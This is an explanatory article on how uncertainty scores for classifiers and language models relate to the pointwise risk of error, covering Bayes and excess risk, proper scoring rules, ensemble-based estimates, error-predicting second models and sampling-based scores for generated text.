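# How predictive uncertainty scores relate to the risk of error in generated text

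## What it means to ask how likely one answer is to be wrong

An uncertainty score is a number that accompanies a machine-learning model's prediction and should be higher when the prediction is less reliable. Much of the theory behind these scores comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers have since applied the scores to language models. A system can withhold an answer with a high score, pass it to a human expert, or show the reader the score as a warning. All of these uses rely on the score as a guide to the risk that this particular answer is wrong. Checking whether it is a good guide requires a definition of risk, which the work on classifiers provides.

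### Risk in a classifier

In univariate classification, a classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, rather than a sequence of words. It first computes a probability for every label on the list, and these probabilities together make up its predictive distribution. For one photograph they might be 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox", so the classifier returns "cat". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a very simple uncertainty score, one minus the largest probability, which is 0.10 in this example.

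Risk needs a loss function, which says how much a prediction costs when the truth turns out to be this or that. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define the pointwise risk of a predictor as its expected loss at a single input:

R(x) = E[ loss(f(x), Y) given X = x ]

Here f(x) is the prediction, Y is the true label, and E is the average over the labels that Y can take for that input. The true label can vary because an input does not always determine it. A blurred photograph, for example, could show either a cat or a fox. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct prediction, then the average loss R(x) is the probability of error at x.

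Suppose 70% of all photographs indistinguishable from this one really show cats. The risk of returning "cat" is then 0.30, while the score computed above was 0.10. The model chooses the label using its own distribution, but how often that label is wrong depends on the true distribution. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, regard pointwise risk, R(x), as a natural measure of a model's expected error, but note that it can't be computed directly because the true distribution is unknown. An uncertainty score is therefore at best an estimate of R(x), and often only a proxy. Part of the risk, called the Bayes risk, would remain even for a perfect model; the rest, called the excess risk, comes from this model's faults.

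Pointwise risk also differs from a model's overall error rate, which is an average over many inputs. A classifier that is right on 95% of a test set has an average risk of about 0.05 on inputs of that kind. The risk could be 0.05 on every input, or near zero on most inputs and near one on a few. Someone deciding whether to trust one prediction needs to know the risk for that particular input.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

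A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question, it computes a predictive distribution over the whole vocabulary for the next token. One token is chosen and added to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution that takes the addition into account. This goes on until the answer ends. Each step looks like a small classification problem, but the answer as a whole comes out of a chain of them. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

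p(answer given x) = p(token 1 given x) × p(token 2 given x, token 1) × ...

An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35. This doesn't necessarily make the answer doubtful, because the remaining probability may be spread over other wordings of the same answer.

Two common ways to choose the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

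The risk of error can refer to a single response or to the process that generates it. If a model asked for the capital of Canada samples "Ottawa" seven times in ten and "Toronto" the other three, the chance of an error before it answers is 0.3. Once it has produced "Toronto", that answer is wrong, and 0.3 describes only the process behind it. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a given response is correct from how often the model would answer the query correctly over repeated samples. The two are the same for a classifier that returns the same label each time, but they can differ for sampled text. In the paper's experiments, queries on which one sampled response was wrong had success rates anywhere between 0 and 1.

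Some evaluations mix the two. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced a widely used score that measures the spread of a model's sampled answers. They computed the score from samples but judged correctness on a separate, greedily decoded answer, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out.

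The correct answer to a trivia question such as "What is the capital of Canada?" does not vary, so the risk that a particular answer is wrong is either 0 or 1. A number in between only makes sense if it reflects the randomness of sampling or describes a group of questions to which this one belongs.

### Uncertainty scores and confidence

Confidence is a narrower notion than an uncertainty score. It is a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the prediction is correct, so one minus the confidence is a direct estimate of the risk of error. An uncertainty score need not be a probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, list several common scores for text that can take any value from zero upwards. One is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, which is about 1.05 for the ten-token answer above and so cannot be a probability itself.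 A score that happens to fall between 0 and 1 is easier to mistake for a probability, even when nobody has shown that it behaves like one.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) draws a different distinction, in which uncertainty is the spread of the possible answers to an input and confidence belongs to one particular answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of this distribution, a standard measure of spread, is 0.94. It describes the question and stays the same whichever city the model prints, whereas each probability describes one answer. Lin and colleagues object to using the spread to predict whether a specific response is correct, and in their experiments answer-specific scores predicted correctness more reliably. The two usages are compatible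 as long as one checks both a score's range and whether it describes a question or an answer.

### Three ways to read a score

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ask what the risk is of making a given prediction for a given input with a given model. This risk is again the pointwise risk, applied to text, and a score should help estimate it. Yet they also adopt the usual test of a score, the rank correlation between scores and errors, which can be perfect even when no score is close to the risk. Saying that a score "reflects the risk" can mean three different things.

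The weakest claim about an uncertainty score is that answers with higher scores are wrong more often. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten doesn't change it.

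On a stronger reading, called calibration, the score, or the confidence derived from it, equals a frequency. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which is right on 75% of the questions for which it states a confidence of 75%.

In the remaining reading, a system answers only when the score is below some threshold, and the claim is that the error rate among the answers it gives stays under a stated limit. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this idea to neural networks with a method that let a user set the limit in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed a top-5 error rate of 2% with a probability of 99.9%, while still answering almost 60% of the test inputs. (A top-5 error means that the true label was missing from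 the model's five best guesses.) Current work on language models uses the same kind of target, such as the 10% acceptable error rate in the multiple-choice experiments of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

A score can correctly rank answers by their risk of error without matching how often such answers are wrong. Suppose a model names four capitals, and each answer comes with a score presented as its probability of error.

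| Capital of | Model's answer | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | right | 0.01 |
| Japan | Tokyo | right | 0.02 |
| Australia | Sydney | wrong | 0.08 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | wrong | 0.10 |

Both wrong answers have higher scores than both right ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores average about 0.05, and half the answers are wrong. If each row stood for a hundred similar questions, chance could not plausibly explain this gap, and the scores would still be far too low. A user who read 0.10 as a one-in-ten chance of error would be badly misled. But if the user had checked some answers beforehand and learned to discard everything scoring above 0.05, they would do very well. Well-ordered scores can therefore be used to limit errors even when they aren't calibrated.

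The frequency reading requires scores to match error rates, which the ordering reading does not, but scores can also meet that requirement without ordering the answers usefully. If all four answers get a score of 0.5, the scores match the error rate exactly, since half the answers are wrong, but they don't separate Paris from Istanbul. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which specific answers are wrong.

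Real models show the same split. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled two of the 42 problems with forecasts of 50–59% and three of the eight with forecasts of 80–89%. Nine successes are too few to estimate any ranking statistic precisely, and the model made these forecasts before its attempts, so they concern what it could do and not whether a finished proof was sound. The gap between the average forecast and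 the success rate is too wide for these caveats to matter much.

Confidence scores can also be too low. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports results on 99 trivia questions for several signals, including P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true when asked about it afterwards. For a DeepSeek model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.920 but averaged 0.776, while 90.9% of the answers were right. Overconfidence is the more familiar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, although accuracy rose strongly with confidence. The models were overconfident on hard question sets and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting nine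 points from every stated confidence would not correct the errors.

### What changes when the answer is text

The definition of risk carries over from labels to text on paper. Two things get in the way of using it.

Text generation has far more possible outputs than classification. A classifier's predictive distribution covers a short list of labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, too many to list their probabilities, so most scores rely on a few sampled answers or on the single answer given. Many of these sequences also mean the same thing, whereas a classifier's labels exclude each other. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these strings is 0.94, the same as it would be if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the answers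 by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Generated text also lacks a simple test of correctness. A classifier can be checked by comparing two labels, but a generated answer can differ from the reference in every word and still be right. Someone therefore has to choose a correctness function, which decides which texts count as errors, before the loss in R(x) has a value. Even a short factual question can have more than one defensible answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. Longer texts can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, consider a model that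 multiplies two matrices and gets most of the entries right. Marking the whole output wrong ignores the correct entries, and marking it character by character gives partial credit to −130 when the answer is 135. They score each entry separately, which works because a matrix product, unlike an essay or a medical summary, has exactly one correct value in every position.

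## How the risk of error is turned into uncertainty scores in classification

A classifier that picks one label from a short list avoids both of these difficulties, but R(x) still depends on the true probabilities. Nobody knows these, so every uncertainty score must use a substitute for them. The substitute that takes the least computation is the model's own predictive distribution.

### The largest probability as a baseline

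In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how well a neural classifier's largest label probability separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. The classifier computes a raw score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Hendrycks and Gimpel recorded the largest probability for every test image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes.

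| Test set | Error rate | AUROC | Mean largest probability on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Low probabilities pick out errors far better than chance on all three collections. Similar tests on film reviews, news articles and part-of-speech tagging gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.96. But AUROC can make a score look more useful than it is when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, averaged over thresholds, 43% of the flagged images were errors, compared with 5% expected by chance. The score therefore helps a great deal, but many of the flagged images were still labelled correctly.

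Hendrycks and Gimpel took the last column as a sign that the largest probability is misleading when viewed on its own. The column is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a perfectly calibrated classifier that gave its chosen class a probability of 0.95 on every image would be wrong on 5% of them, and its mean probability on those errors would be 0.95. Their stronger evidence is that the digit classifier, when fed random noise, gave its chosen digit a probability of about 91%, although there was no digit to recognise. Softmax makes such results more likely, because exponentials turn modest differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities.

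Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat for detecting inputs unlike the training data. This success doesn't establish what the baseline score estimates, so we need to look more closely at pointwise risk.

### Bayes risk and excess risk

Write p for the true probabilities of the labels at input x, and q for the probabilities the model gives them. If every error costs 1 and the model returns label m, the risk is 1 − p_m. Someone who knew p could do no better than return the label with the largest true probability, and would still face a risk of 1 − max p. Adding and subtracting max p splits the model's risk into two parts:

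R(x) = (1 − max p) + (max p − p_m)

The left-hand part is the Bayes risk and the right-hand part is the excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues define the same split for any loss. The Bayes risk is the risk of the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss at each input, and the excess risk is the model's risk minus the Bayes risk.

Many researchers identify the two parts with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with the blurred photograph that could show a cat or a fox. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training set contained only a few pictures of a rare breed of dog. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, at least if the inputs stay the same. A sharper photograph of the same animal would be a different input x, with its own Bayes risk.

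Excess risk can come from training on too little data or stopping too early, which Lahlou and colleagues call approximation uncertainty. It can also come from misspecification, where no model of the chosen kind matches the Bayes predictor, just as no straight line matches a curve. More data of the same sort will not remove this part of the excess risk.

A person deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the sum of the two parts, since errors caused by a blurred photograph and errors caused by poor training count equally. Chow's rule for abstaining also compares this sum with the penalty for giving no answer. The separate parts are more useful to a developer deciding whether to collect more data.

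### Proper scoring rules

Zero-one loss evaluates only the label a model returns. Most training methods and many uncertainty scores use a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to the whole predicted distribution q when the true label is y. Under the standard definition, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025), a rule is proper if no distribution has a lower expected penalty than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher one.

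Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test, such as 1 − q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gives to the true label. If the true probabilities of three labels are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that outputs these probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.54. A model that puts all its probability on the first label has a lower expected penalty of 0.40, so training with this penalty would reward overconfidence.

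The log score, −ln q_y, is strictly proper. Its expected value, −Σ p_k ln q_k, is the cross-entropy. Setting q equal to p gives the Bayes risk, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is the entropy of the true distribution. Subtracting one from the other leaves Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when q matches p. The Brier score is strictly proper as well. It adds up the squared differences between q and a list that has 1 for the true label and 0 everywhere else. Kotelevskii and Panov work out the risks for these and other rules:

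| Loss | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 − max p | max p − p_m | 1 − p_m |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p_k² | Σ (p_k − q_k)² | 1 − Σ p_k² + Σ (p_k − q_k)² |
| Log | −Σ p_k ln p_k | Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k) | −Σ p_k ln q_k |

The rows follow one pattern. Each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function G of the probabilities. The Bayes risk is −G(p), and the excess risk is the height of G at p above the tangent to G drawn at q:

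excess risk = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q) · (p − q)

This quantity is a Bregman divergence. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so the excess risk can't be negative. Kotelevskii and Panov list zero-one loss among the strictly proper rules, but it is only proper. A model that outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) returns the same label as one that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so both have the same zero-one risk whichever distribution is true. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities are accurate.

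### An example with three classes

In this example, the true probabilities are still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the model's are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so it returns the second label. The last column below gives the model's estimate of its risk, calculated by replacing p with q in the formula for total risk.

| Loss | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
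| Brier | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Log (in nats) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A user who relied on the model's estimate would expect three errors in ten such cases but get seven. In every row, the estimate is below even the Bayes risk, which is the risk of a perfect model.

Using q as both the true distribution and the prediction makes the excess risk zero by construction. One minus the largest probability, the baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is therefore the risk of error if the model is assumed to be perfect. Under the same assumption, the entropy of the predictive distribution is the risk under log loss.

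Only the zero-one row contains probabilities of error. The other losses can rank inputs differently. Suppose that for input A the true and predicted probabilities are both (0.6, 0.4), while for input B the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the predicted ones are (0.99, 0.01). The model is more likely to be wrong on A, where its risk of error is 0.4, than on B, where it is 0.3. Yet its log risk is 0.67 on A and 1.39 on B, because log loss is very large when the true class is the one predicted with probability 0.01. A score that estimates log risk well may therefore be only a mediocre predictor of errors.

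### Averaging over several plausible models

Bayesian statistics offers a less circular substitute for the truth. Many settings of a model's parameters fit the training data about equally well, and the posterior distribution weights each setting according to the data and some prior assumptions. Calculating it exactly for a large neural network takes too much computing power, so researchers commonly use a deep ensemble, which means they train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and treat the results as a sample of plausible models.

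Kotelevskii and Panov use these models in place of the true distribution. They either compute the risk against each model and average the risks, or average the models' probabilities and compute the risk against the resulting distribution. The same two options apply to the prediction, so there are four ways to estimate the excess risk.

Suppose one model assigns two labels the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another assigns them (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each model's own output has an entropy of 0.33. The difference of 0.37 is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the label. If both models had output (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average would still be 0.69, but the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information therefore distinguishes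 disagreement between models from ambiguity they agree on, and it has become a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The other estimates give different numbers for the same two models:

| Stand-in for the truth | Predicting distribution | Name of the estimate | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in turn | Each model in turn | Expected pairwise KL | 0.88 |
| Each model in turn | Average | Mutual information | 0.37 |
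| Average | Each model in turn | Reverse mutual information | 0.51 |
| Average | Average | None | 0 |

Kotelevskii and Panov show that none of the four is always above or always below the true excess risk. Which one comes closest depends on whether the ensemble overestimates or underestimates the total risk, which nobody can tell for a given input.

For the Bayes risk, they do recommend one estimate, the average of the models' entropies. They argue that it is an upper bound on the true Bayes risk, tighter than the entropy of the averaged distribution. But the argument assumes that the true distribution never has a higher entropy than a model's, and overconfident models violate this assumption. In the three-class example, the model's entropy is 0.80 nats, below the true entropy of 0.90 nats.

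Their experiments used ensembles of 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added noisy versions, in which they randomly swapped labels between certain pairs of classes to create aleatoric uncertainty. In a further version they hid one class or another from six of the 20 networks, which made the ensemble disagree more. The AUROCs for telling wrong predictions from right ones, averaged over the different ways of estimating each risk, were:

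| Data | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, six networks missing a class | 0.937 | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 with noisy labels | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.825 |

On clean CIFAR-10, the choice of estimate hardly matters. Elsewhere, the excess-risk estimates do worst. The theory predicts this for noisy labels, because networks that have all learned the same noise should not disagree about it. Hiding classes creates disagreement that reflects the six affected networks more than the ensemble's errors. Estimates of the total risk are the best or nearly the best in every row except the one with hidden classes.

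Excess risk was better than Bayes risk at detecting blurred versions of the training images, where the correct labels stay the same. On blurred CIFAR-10 it scored 0.878, compared with 0.844 for Bayes risk. When the new images belonged to none of the known classes, Bayes risk usually did better, often by a wide margin. Kotelevskii and Panov illustrate the likely reason with a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a pigeon. No true probability of "cat" exists for the pigeon, so the ensemble has nothing to approximate. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, keeps the same framework.

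### A dispute over what the approximations measure

In October 2024 a second group proposed a similar framework with the roles of model and truth reversed. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, also start from a cross-entropy, but they average over labels drawn from the model and penalise each label by how improbable it is under the truth:

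−Σ q_k ln p_k = entropy of q + KL divergence of q from p

In the three-class example, this comes to 1.175 nats (0.802 + 0.373). Kotelevskii and Panov's version gives 1.303 nats (0.898 + 0.405) for the same example.

More importantly, the two papers define aleatoric uncertainty differently. Kotelevskii and Panov define it as the entropy of the true distribution, which is a fixed property of the data. Schweighofer and colleagues define it as the uncertainty that comes from predicting with a particular model's distribution, so replacing the model would change it. The predicted entropy of 0.80 is therefore the correct value under the second definition, but a poor estimate of the true value of 0.90 under the first.

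Schweighofer and colleagues arrange the possible scores in a grid, according to which model makes the prediction and how the truth is approximated. The predicting model can be a single network, the average of an ensemble, or a network drawn afresh for each prediction. The truth can be approximated by one reference network, the ensemble average, or every network in turn. Most earlier measures, including mutual information, fit in a cell of the grid.

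They tested the grid with ensembles of ten networks on four image collections, including both CIFAR sets. They used each score to discard between none and half of the predictions, most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy of the rest over these discard rates. When a single network made the predictions, its own entropy gave 87.50%, and comparing it with every other member of the ensemble gave 88.24%, the best result for a single network. When the averaged ensemble made the predictions, a single network's entropy gave 89.20%, and the best score built for the average gave 90.30%. A score should thus match the model whose errors it is meant to predict. However, these gains are small compared with the improvement from almost any score over a baseline, presumably discarding at random, which gave 79.67% for the single network.

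The two groups' results agree on other points. Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic measures were the best detectors of unfamiliar images in only one of 16 pairs of datasets, but did well on moderately corrupted versions of familiar images. They also found that many of the total and aleatoric scores ranked inputs almost identically on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data, so the dispute over definitions has few practical consequences when the data are familiar.

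Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, attribute the disagreement to Schweighofer and colleagues confusing two kinds of risk. Objective risk, which measures how correct a model is, averages a loss over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. Subjective risk, which measures how realistic the model's outputs are, averages over outcomes drawn from the model.

A classifier that returns its top label is wrong as often as the true label differs from it, so its risk of error is an objective risk. Fishkov and colleagues, who come from both groups, also average over the true distribution and treat the Bayes risk as independent of the model. The reversed order still matters when a question has one correct answer and a system samples its reply. The chance of error then comes from averaging over the model's own draws, as with the language model that sampled "Toronto"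 three times in ten.

Ensembles are also least practical for large language models. Schweighofer and colleagues note that work on these models has mostly relied on the aleatoric uncertainty of a single model, and even that has to be estimated by sampling for sequences of words.

### When all the models share a mistake

Alamri and colleagues split the expected subjective risk of a set of models into three terms. Under log loss, one is the models' average entropy and another is their disagreement, which equals the mutual information. The third, which they call grounding, is the divergence between the averaged prediction and the true distribution. The first two can be computed from the models' outputs, but grounding also requires the true distribution.

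Suppose that ten networks all output (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in the three-class example. Their disagreement is zero and their average entropy is 0.802 nats. The prediction's entire error is in the grounding term, which is 0.373 nats. This term can't be computed from the ten outputs alone, because they would be the same if (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) were the true probabilities. Under zero-one loss, the risk estimated from the ensemble would be 0.30, as it was for the single model, while the true risk is 0.70.

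Lahlou and colleagues raised this objection to deep ensembles earlier, arguing that if every network tends to fail in the same systematic way, the variance between them will not reflect that failure. They think the usual cause is misspecification, which they expect to be common. Even when some setting of the parameters would match the truth, limited computing time, prior assumptions and the biases of the training algorithm can keep a network from reaching it. Networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure share these limits.

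As the training set grows, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the best model it can represent, which still differs from the truth, so disagreement shrinks towards zero even though part of the excess risk remains. For a related reason, Alamri and colleagues object to calling mutual information "epistemic", because nothing in its formula refers to learning or to what further data would change. Li, Qiu and Shi similarly criticise the usual variance-based terms in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, because both are computed from model outputs alone and so mix randomness in the data with the effects of misspecification.

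Despite these objections, averaging did help to rank errors in the experiments above, so the networks evidently made many mistakes that they did not share. But finding out how many mistakes they do share requires information from outside the models, and the obvious source is a set of inputs with known labels.

### Training a second model on observed errors

DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, estimates a trained classifier's risk from labelled examples that were not used to train it. It records the classifier's loss on each example, then trains a second model to predict that loss from the input by minimising squared error. The second model's output, e(x), estimates the pointwise risk. Where an estimate of the Bayes risk exists, subtracting it from e(x) gives an estimate of the excess risk.

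With zero-one loss, every recorded loss is either 0 or 1, and the value that minimises squared error is their average. On a hundred held-out inputs like the one in the three-class example, the classifier returns the second label every time and is wrong on about 70, so the second model learns a risk of about 0.7. This estimate doesn't require knowing p, and it would be the same even if ten networks had all agreed on the wrong label. For judging an answer, e(x) is already the right quantity, so the subtraction is unnecessary.

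The second model has to be trained on the classifier's losses on held-out examples. A flexible network fits its training examples closely, so its losses on them are too small and would lead the second model to underestimate the risk. Retraining the classifier creates another problem, because the old errors no longer describe the new classifier. To address this, Lahlou and colleagues give the second model extra inputs, such as the disagreement within an ensemble or an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the training data. In their tests of settings where the training set keeps growing, the input x alone was not enough.

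Their main classification experiment trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers that belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They had no unfamiliar images for training the second model, so they split the ten classes into groups, trained on all but one group, and recorded the losses on the group left out. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on the house numbers, and the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

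| Method | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

MC-Dropout gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. DUE combines a network with a statistical model that tracks distance from the training data. DEUP ranks the losses better than the ensemble and ties with it at detecting unfamiliar images. DEUP's inputs included DUE's variance, so the increase from DUE's 0.378 to DEUP's 0.426 in ranking the losses is a fair measure of the combined contribution of the second model and the estimate of familiarity.

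The experiment tests only for misplaced confidence on unfamiliar images. The correct output for every house number was zero for all ten classes, so the loss depended only on how much probability the network gave to classes that could not apply. The experiment does not show how well DEUP detects a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images of cats and ships, the kind of detection that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured with AUROCs. The rank correlation also does not show whether the predicted losses have the right size. Lahlou and colleagues provide better evidence on size from a test outside classification, in which they predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. The ensemble consistently underestimated its errors in that test, while DEUP's estimates had the right order of magnitude.

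In error prediction, the second model can only give an average over inputs that it fails to tell apart. If the classifier is wrong on 70% of one kind of input and 10% of another, and the two kinds are equally common, a second model that can't distinguish them will predict a 40% risk of error for both. The second model also needs labelled examples that resemble the inputs it will be used on. If it was trained only on errors in daylight photographs, its estimates for night photographs are extrapolations. Leaving out whole classes during training, as Lahlou and colleagues did, exposes the second model to one kind of unfamiliar input, but the developer has to guess in advance which kinds will matter. Probes, which predict a language model's errors from its internal activations, also need labelled examples that resemble the inputs they will be used on.

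## Scores taken from the spread of a language model's possible answers

Most uncertainty scores for language models measure how well an answer agrees with other answers the same model could have given to the same question. These alternatives are used in place of the missing correct answer. The score is low when they agree with the answer and high when they don't. Unlike a second model trained to predict errors, most of these scores don't require examples with known answers.

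Daheim, Meister and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe minimum-Bayes-risk decoding as choosing a model's output according to its expected risk. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, use the same expected risk as an uncertainty score:

estimated risk of y = E[ r(y, y′) ], with y′ drawn from the model

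Here y is the answer, y′ is another possible answer to the same question, and r(y, y′) is the cost of giving y if y′ were correct. This is the formula for pointwise risk with a draw from the model in place of the true label. It therefore gives the risk under the assumption that the model's distribution is the true one, just as one minus the largest probability does for a classifier. (Despite the name, it is not the Bayes risk of the previous section, which averages over the true distribution.)

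The choice of r determines the score:

| Loss | r(y, y′) | Estimated risk of y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the strings differ, otherwise 0 | 1 − probability of the string y |
| Meaning match | 1 if the meanings differ, otherwise 0 | 1 − probability of y's meaning |
| Graded similarity | 1 − s(y, y′), where s runs from 0 to 1 | average dissimilarity between y and the alternatives |

Vashurin and colleagues derive the exact-match and graded results. The meaning-match result is the special case of the graded one where s is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

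### The capital of Australia under three losses

Suppose a model's possible answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" have these probabilities:

| Meaning | Probabilities of the wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Canberra | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model returns its most likely string, the single word "Sydney". The estimated risk is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 under exact match and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 under meaning match. For graded similarity, suppose two answers that name the same city have a similarity of 1, while "Sydney" and "Canberra" have a similarity of 0.4 because both are Australian cities. The average dissimilarity is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

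The answer is wrong, so its actual loss is 1. Exact match gives the closest estimate, but only because it counts "It's Sydney" as disagreeing with "Sydney". The meaning-match figure of 0.3 is the most sensible estimate from the model's distribution, and it is far too low.

All three numbers come from the same distribution and differ only in what counts as agreement between answers. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) argue in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that a statement about uncertainty is precise only if the analyst specifies what counts as agreement. For example, a model that sometimes answers "Edinburgh" and sometimes "Edinborough" is uncertain about the spelling but not about the city.

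### The probability of a single string

The exact-match score needs only p(y), the product of the token probabilities. For anything longer than a few words this product is tiny, so researchers usually work with its negative logarithm, the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(y) = −ln p(y) = −Σ ln p(token t given the question and the earlier tokens)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer y, −ln p(y), ranks answers in the same order as 1 − p(y). The string "Sydney", with a probability of 0.3, has an NLL of 1.20 nats.

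No token has a probability above 1, so an extra token can never lower the NLL, and long answers tend to have high scores. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, L:

length-normalised NLL = NLL(y) / L

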